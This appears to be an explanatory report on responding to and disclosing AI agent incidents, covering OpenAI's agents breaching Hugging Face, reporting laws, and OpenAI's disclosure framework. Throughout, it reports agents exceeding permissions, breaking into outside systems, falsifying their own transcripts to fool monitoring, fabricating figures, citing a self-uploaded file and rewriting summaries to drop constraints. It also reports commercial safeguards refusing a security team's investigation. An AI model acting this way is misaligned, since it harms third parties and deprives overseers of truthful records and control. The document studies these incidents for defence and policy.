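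The agents at OpenAI also tried to alter what their own transcripts showed, because they wrongly believed that the program scoring them would check the transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An investigator could easily miss a few false entries in a transcript of thousands of lines. The agencies want people to verify the key facts and models from outside the original model's family to cross-check them.

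People can't read everything in a case this large. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. Their figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore estimates, but such errors would hardly change the conclusion that hundreds of agents took part.

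OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so they can't explain why the run continued after 27 June.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. Johnson describes critics who think the laboratories already rely too heavily on METR, Redwood and a few similar groups, and who ask why the laboratories don't use established security firms. OpenAI did hire one, CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The two kinds of expertise seem complementary, since security firms know how to trace an intruder through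 a network and model researchers are better placed to work out why the agents entered it.

There is still no agreed explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report says they were trying to find solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, because many already had a way to produce the answers but feared the program would reject them. Investigators of a criminal break-in can often leave motive to the police, but here the motive came partly from OpenAI's test, so the company needs to understand it to prevent a repetition. Hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that wanted to fool the scoring program.

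TechRadar's opinion piece gives further reasons to keep logs for months. OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days afterwards, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Lawyers will also ask for records, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. National Law Review notes that the agencies' guidance doesn't address legal privilege. It advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, and to plan for this before an incident.

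### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its AI-based monitoring had flagged unusual patterns in the server logs. The company then turned to commercial AI models for help analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions.

When Hugging Face investigated a cyberattack driven by an AI agent, the safeguards on the models it first used repeatedly blocked its requests. Kumari explains in *Decoded* that the models couldn't distinguish a security team studying a real attack from somebody planning one. The requests contained the attacker's commands and exploits, which such safeguards are designed to detect. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging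 Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident. Running the model themselves also keeps stolen passwords and attack data inside the organisation.

This put the defenders at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do, while Hugging Face was using models with the safeguards on. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) cites no test of how often the refusals occurred, but reports that they renewed criticism of such restrictions. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, argued that the restrictions put American models at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

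The objection is reasonable for genuine defenders, but a model that helped anyone who claimed to be investigating a break-in would also help attackers who said the same. Verifying defenders in advance seems a better solution. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict their most capable cybersecurity models to particular programmes, although an organisation that applies only after an attack may not get access in time. A small shop probably can't run its own model either, but it could ask its security supplier now which model they would use and whether they have tried it on real attack logs.

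Much of Hugging Face's other work was conventional. It fixed the flaws, tightened access, replaced the stolen credentials, told the police and hired outside specialists. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. When OpenAI contacted it again on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's responders had found. Hugging Face therefore limited the damage before it knew who or what had attacked it.

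### Repairing and restarting

Practice 7 is meant to prevent restarts like OpenAI's on 7 July. The rebuilt package service had come online early on 6 July, with the known route to administrator rights closed. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so the repair may have looked sound. But less than two days after the rebuild, agents had found another way out through the same service.

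The rebuild also erased the message board, but not whatever the agents had learned from using it. Some of the agents that created the new board ran on a model trained while the old board and the internet connection were available, so a clean server was not enough to return the system to its earlier state. This problem is rare in ordinary security work, because restoring a computer from a clean backup normally removes the intruder's changes.

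For incidents during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which means making repairs that neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if engineers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a forbidden plan, the model might stop making such plans, or it might only stop writing them down. In the second case, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would become less useful.

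Before a restart, operators should rebuild from versions they have verified and confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. The agencies also suggest replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. A replay is a sensible minimum, but it tests only the route the agent took last time, and OpenAI's agents got out by a different one, so people should also try new ways past the controls. The agencies recommend using AI systems for this too, but only where an action outside the exercise couldn't harm critical systems.

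Responders should also fix the task the agents were given. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 problems in the hacking test had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods. Removing unsolvable problems, or giving agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck, might prevent more trouble than adding another network filter, and would cost less.

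After the breach, OpenAI removed the package service from that research environment and began requiring stricter isolation for the agents' computers. It is allowing work to resume case by case, with conditions on network access and monitoring. The agencies want operators to record the decision to restart and the remaining risk, which makes it harder for a team to resume just because the service works again.

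The shop could also restart the agent in stages. Staff would first run it on a test customer and confirm that the payment system rejects a $40 refund, that the rejected attempt appears in the log and that the stop button works. The agent could then draft refunds for a week without sending them. If it had been paying the wrong customers because an order lookup kept failing, staff should also make the lookup fail on purpose and see what the agent does.

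### The first hour compared

If an agent is copying customer records to an outside website, staff should cut it off before they understand why it is doing so. The first minutes of a harmful-text case call for nearly the opposite response. For example, staff may need to keep the conversation open if a chatbot has encouraged a teenager to harm herself.

An engineer can halt the agent before reading its reasoning, whereas a reviewer has to read the teenager's messages immediately to judge the danger. The times in the table are illustrative, and a larger team would do several of the steps at the same time.

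| Minutes | A chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm | The shop's agent copies customer records to an outside website |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Safety staff read the recent messages and judge whether she is in immediate danger | The engineer on call halts the agent and all similar copies |
| 5–15 | Make sure the replies calm her and offer human help; call emergency services or a parent if the danger warrants it | Revoke the agent's credentials and block the outside address |
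| 15–30 | Save the full conversation, the model version and the system prompt | Save the machine's state, tool calls, network logs and database records |
| 30–45 | Search for other users who received similar replies | List the records that left, and look for logins, files or messages the agent created |
| 45–60 | Correct the prompt or filter, and have someone follow up on her safety | Ask the website's owner to remove the data, call a lawyer and move refunds to staff |
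| Before closing or restarting | Confirm that similar conversations now get a safe reply | Confirm that the repaired limits, monitors and stop button work |

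## Notifying affected parties, governments and the public

When the shop's agent copies customer records to an outside website, the shop's lawyer has to work out whom the shop must tell and how soon. The customers may need to watch for fraud, and a regulator may expect a report within days. The shop's legal duties depend mainly on what harm followed, what kind of company runs the system and whose data it held, so some serious agent incidents create no duty to tell anyone.

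### What the main laws require

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that trigger a report. It finds that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each define a narrower category but leave the general term "incident" undefined.

The EU's category is the "serious incident", an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

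- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near-miss doesn't qualify, because something on the list has to have happened. California's "critical safety incident" covers four situations:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
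- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control over a frontier model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last can apply before anyone is hurt. Its threshold is high, because the statute reserves "catastrophic" for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York first planned its own definition but later adopted California's. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that Illinois has passed a law with essentially the same definition. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect at the beginning of 2027.

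The table lists these laws alongside two older duties to report data breaches and cyberattacks. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Its deadlines run from the moment a provider becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
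|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | A serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The market surveillance authority where it happened |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
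| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | As in California | 72 hours | A state office for AI oversight |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Whoever controls the personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours; people at high risk must hear without undue delay | The data protection authority, and sometimes the people affected |
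| US securities rules | Listed companies | A cybersecurity incident the company judges material | 4 business days after that judgment | Investors, through a public filing |

Article 73, in the first row, applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the duties for those systems in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, also from National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then. The postponement doesn't affect general-purpose models. The Act itself requires developers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the Code sets numerical deadlines for doing so.

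None of the first four rows covers the shop, which neither develops a frontier model nor uses AI for a high-risk purpose. Its duties come from data protection law. If the copied records belong to customers in Europe, the shop has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, whether an agent, a thief or a careless employee copied them. American states also have breach laws, but most apply only if a name is leaked with something like a bank or Social Security number, so a leaked home address alone usually wouldn't count.

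### Two events under the same rules

Suppose a laboratory is testing an agent. The agent finds a password that a European university has exposed by mistake and logs in to the university's server, though nobody told it to. It reads no personal data, changes nothing and leaves. Separately, the same laboratory's general-purpose chatbot gives a woman in Europe a dangerous schedule for stopping her epilepsy drugs. She follows it and has a seizure that leaves her with a lasting injury.

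| Rule | The agent logs in, no damage | The chatbot's advice leads to a serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No: none of the listed harms occurred | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk, which a general-purpose one usually doesn't |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear: the login may or may not be a "serious cybersecurity breach" | Yes, within 15 days |
| California and New York | Almost certainly not | No: nobody lost control of the model, and one injury is far below the catastrophic threshold |
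| GDPR | No: the agent read no personal data | No: no data leaked |
| US securities rules | Only if the laboratory is listed and judges the event material | No: it isn't a cybersecurity incident |

The American state laws would cover neither event. California's companion-chatbot law wouldn't either, since it requires operators to report yearly counts of crisis referrals, not individual injuries. The European Code is the only instrument in the table that clearly covers the injury, and it may also cover the login. If the agent had left messages on a public website without breaking in, it is hard to see which rule would apply.

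Even when notification is clearly required, the laboratory must first learn of the harm. No security alert goes off when a user follows bad medical advice at home, so the laboratory may hear of it only from the user's family, a journalist or a court. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, and the share would presumably be much higher for injuries that happen away from the computer.

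In the login case, if the agent had read students' files, the GDPR duty to tell the authority would have fallen on the university, which controls the data. But the university might not have known about the access. The laboratory has the transcript, but the rules in the table might not require it to tell anyone.

Criminal law doesn't help much, because the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta conclude that when an agent acts by itself, nobody can be identified as clearly responsible. That may go a little far, since a company would find it harder to deny intent if it kept running an agent it knew was breaking into other people's servers. They also note that most of the reported agent attacks exposed no personal data, so data breach laws wouldn't have covered those either.

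### The first European investigation

The uncertain entry in the table is already in dispute. OpenAI reported the July breach of Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office, which, according to Fischer and Presta, judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the damage to property was arguably not serious. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI has also signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches, so arguing that the rules didn't cover this one would be awkward.

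Fischer and Presta write that no agent breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition. The Hugging Face breach may come closest. The agents that altered their own transcripts did so in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception, and a lawyer could argue that altering them was deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. But the law also requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company that would have to report the incident is the first to judge whether its own model's behaviour meets that requirement.

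### What the October guidance adds

Practices 8 to 10 of the guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA fill some of these gaps for companies that choose to follow them. National Law Review summarises all three practices.

Under practice 8, an operator tells the parties whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those that weren't the final target. In the Hugging Face case, the operator would have many parties to tell. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* notes that the agents created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack. It also includes a Reuters report that they compromised a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company. The agents used the link service and that customer to reach their target, and both were left with cleanup to do. In the university example, the laboratory would notify the university under practice 8, although no law in the table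 clearly requires it to.

The agencies also want operators to give victims' responders timelines and transcripts, which would have saved Hugging Face a good deal of work. However, transcripts can be dangerous to hand over because an agent's log may contain passwords it stole from other organisations. The operator needs to remove those before sending the log to a victim.

Practice 9 covers notifying governments. Operators first meet their legal duties, including any obligation to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They can then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies ask that these reports focus on what the agent did without permission and why. An ordinary breach report would describe the compromised server and the stolen key, but it might not mention that the intruder was an AI agent undergoing a test.

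Under Practice 10, operators should share details with the public where appropriate, as early as feasible. "Where appropriate" leaves the decision to the operator, which has an obvious interest in the outcome.

A deployer such as the shop may be at the end of this chain. If the supplier's model starts misbehaving for other customers, the shop needs to know before its own agent does the same. National Law Review advises companies to review the notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity clauses in their contracts with model developers. A small shop can't negotiate much with a large supplier, but before choosing one it can ask two or three suppliers which incidents they would tell it about and compare their answers.

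### The wiki that OpenAI kept quiet about

In September 2026, outside researchers exposed an episode of the kind that the laws miss. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes their report. The researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, found roughly 17,000 posts (about 18,000 according to The Next Web) by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode.

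OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki activity for weeks, according to Reuters. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI didn't consider the activity a security incident and said it resembled behaviour the company had already described. OpenAI had followed an ordinary security playbook for the Hugging Face case but saw the wiki activity as a research finding. That distinction is a reasonable way to decide which team investigates, but it is a much less convincing reason for staying silent, because whoever ran the wiki had thousands of posts to delete and no way of knowing where they came from.

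The Next Web disputes OpenAI's claim that no clear reporting standard existed, pointing out that OpenAI had signed the EU Code. But it concedes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the Code's categories.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI had often waited to report several cases together, or had included them in the documentation for a new model.

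Any employee can now flag a case. Safety and alignment staff establish what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, then decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
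| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, possibly with outside parties to notify or a broader safety review | None |

The first two targets are quick by the standards of the past year, but the cases most likely to have hurt somebody outside OpenAI go on the track without a deadline. A company could commit to publishing a short notice by a fixed date and adding the details later, even when it has good reasons, such as an unpatched flaw, to hold back a full account while it investigates. The EU's draft form for serious incidents works this way. Companies at first report only what went wrong and the likely cause, and they give the root cause in the final report.

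The six cases are examples of behaviour that would otherwise go unreported. In one, a user asked for a company's earnings figures. The model searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission, still failed to find the figures, and then made some up. In another, the user wanted a source for an answer the model had worked out about the sizes of lakes, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited it. In a third, an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue long tasks, adding instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. Few of the six cases would meet any legal definition in the table, but a business that relies on the model's citations would want to know that it had cited its own file.

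OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and don't indicate how often such incidents happen. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that one case, in which a model uploaded a file in order to cite it, dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report such incidents to the US government. It also wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, but for now its own staff decide what to publish. NDTV notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public.

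### More than a hundred notices

OpenAI also began searching its past activity for third parties its models had affected. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, the company sends a notice if a model may have bypassed a third party's security controls or impaired an online service, or if misaligned behaviour harmed a website or service in some other way. The last category includes what OpenAI calls "agent spam", such as posts on a public wiki that somebody has to clean up. Under these criteria, the owner of DSEwiki and the university in the example would both get a notice.

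On 25 September OpenAI spoke of dozens of notices. A week later, Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reported that the number had passed 100 and that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) says the higher figure covers notices sent by 26 September, so the difference is probably due more to vague wording than to new cases overnight. The total includes only organisations told so far, in a review that will take months, and it doesn't separate those that suffered a break-in from those affected by a few stray posts.

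OpenAI generally withholds the names of the parties it notifies and lets them decide whether to speak publicly. This protects a university that hasn't yet fixed the flaw an agent used. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company has told everyone it should have.

The review also found that ChatGPT users were affected. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that research agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The data included images from ChatGPT users, which the agents had posted to image-hosting sites. The AI Incident Database lists this as a separate incident with 53 instances. OpenAI has been having the images removed. A notice to the hosting site can get an image taken down, but it doesn't tell the person whose picture was online. Ordinary data breach law may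 well apply here, because OpenAI held the images itself. If any of them put a European user at high risk, the GDPR would require the company to tell that user directly.

### Twelve weeks for Medicare

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox.

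Roughly eight weeks of the delay came before OpenAI knew, and four came after. Better monitoring would shorten the first period. The second was OpenAI's choice, and it has apologised, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. The choice of inbox was a separate failure. A company that tests agents on the open internet could look up government agencies' security contacts in advance.

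Australia had reason to want early notice, even if the portal held only statistics. The portal's staff could then have closed the route the agent took, checked whether anyone else had used it, and kept logs they might otherwise have deleted after 60 days.

Delays at other companies occurred at different stages. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. That puts the discovery in late September, not long before the company told the police, so almost all of the delay was in detecting the false tip. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test run by an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

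IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger from Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents. The ledger covers 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

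The count comes from Manifold, a vendor that benefits if buyers worry about agents. The 70-day median also combines the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it then took to disclose it. These delays call for different remedies, as the Medicare and Philadelphia cases show. Incidents that are still secret have no disclosure date, so the ledger leaves them out, and the true median is probably longer.

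The missing details seem easier to fix than the delay. A shop that knew the model's version could check within minutes whether its own agent runs on it. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that the public catalogue of software flaws is a decent template for such disclosures, and that companies may need to tell a product's users before everyone else.

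### Should near-miss reports be compulsory?

Most of the laws above require a report only after serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite proposals from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, that would require companies to report all incidents, however mild, and near-misses.

The best argument for reporting near-misses is that they reveal the same weaknesses as disasters, with much less harm. Eurasia Review points out that when the UK's AI Security Institute published its account of the agent that tried to plant malicious code, other testers could look for the same faults in their own set-ups before anyone was hurt. Reports can also expose a pattern that no single company sees. If agents at four laboratories left notes on public websites, that would suggest a problem with how the industry trains its models, whereas a single case would look like a curiosity.

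Voluntary sharing might achieve this without a law. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from formal notice to a designated authority. Near-misses fit well in the exchange. But the past year's voluntary disclosures often came after a journalist or outside researcher had already found the story, and near-misses usually leave nothing for outsiders to find.

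The most practical objection is the workload. The large company in the earlier monitoring example, whose agents committed ten violations a day, would file 3,650 reports a year if it had to report each one. An authority that supervised a hundred such companies would receive a thousand reports a day and could read very few of them properly. Small developers would struggle most because they have no compliance department to write the reports. Eurasia Review suggests common templates and narrowly drawn rules to keep the burden proportionate. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what separates a near-miss from an incident, or whether a failure that recurs fifty times counts as one event or fifty. The answers would greatly change the number of reports.

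A detailed incident report may describe a flaw that can still be exploited or contain a customer's private data, so publishing it in full would be unwise. Regulators could receive the technical version while the public gets a summary of the incident, its consequences and the changes the company made. California already exempts critical safety incident reports from its public-records law.

Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer, because a near-miss report is a written admission that a company's controls nearly failed. If the same control later fails and hurts somebody, the victim's lawyer will seek that report. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and The Next Web mentions a reported investigation by California's attorney general. A company that fears such demands can write vaguer reports, or search its logs less thoroughly to have less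 to report.

Aviation has had a partial solution to this problem for decades. American pilots who promptly report unintentionally breaking a rule to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, provided there was no accident or crime. Lawmakers could similarly stop courts from using a near-miss report against the company that filed it, while leaving the underlying logs open to investigators. Victims would lose little, since they could still use the logs to prove what happened, and companies would have less reason to avoid looking for near misses.

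Even with that protection, requiring a separate report for every blocked tool call seems unwise. A narrower duty would cover near-misses in which an agent had already got past at least one control, or in which only an outsider's caution prevented harm, as in the UK tests. Companies could report the rest as quarterly totals. For example, if the shop's agent requested a $40 refund, above its $25 limit, and the payment system refused, the company would only add the attempt to its quarterly total. If the agent had first found a way around the limit, the company would have to report the incident separately, even if a supervisor stopped the payment in time.
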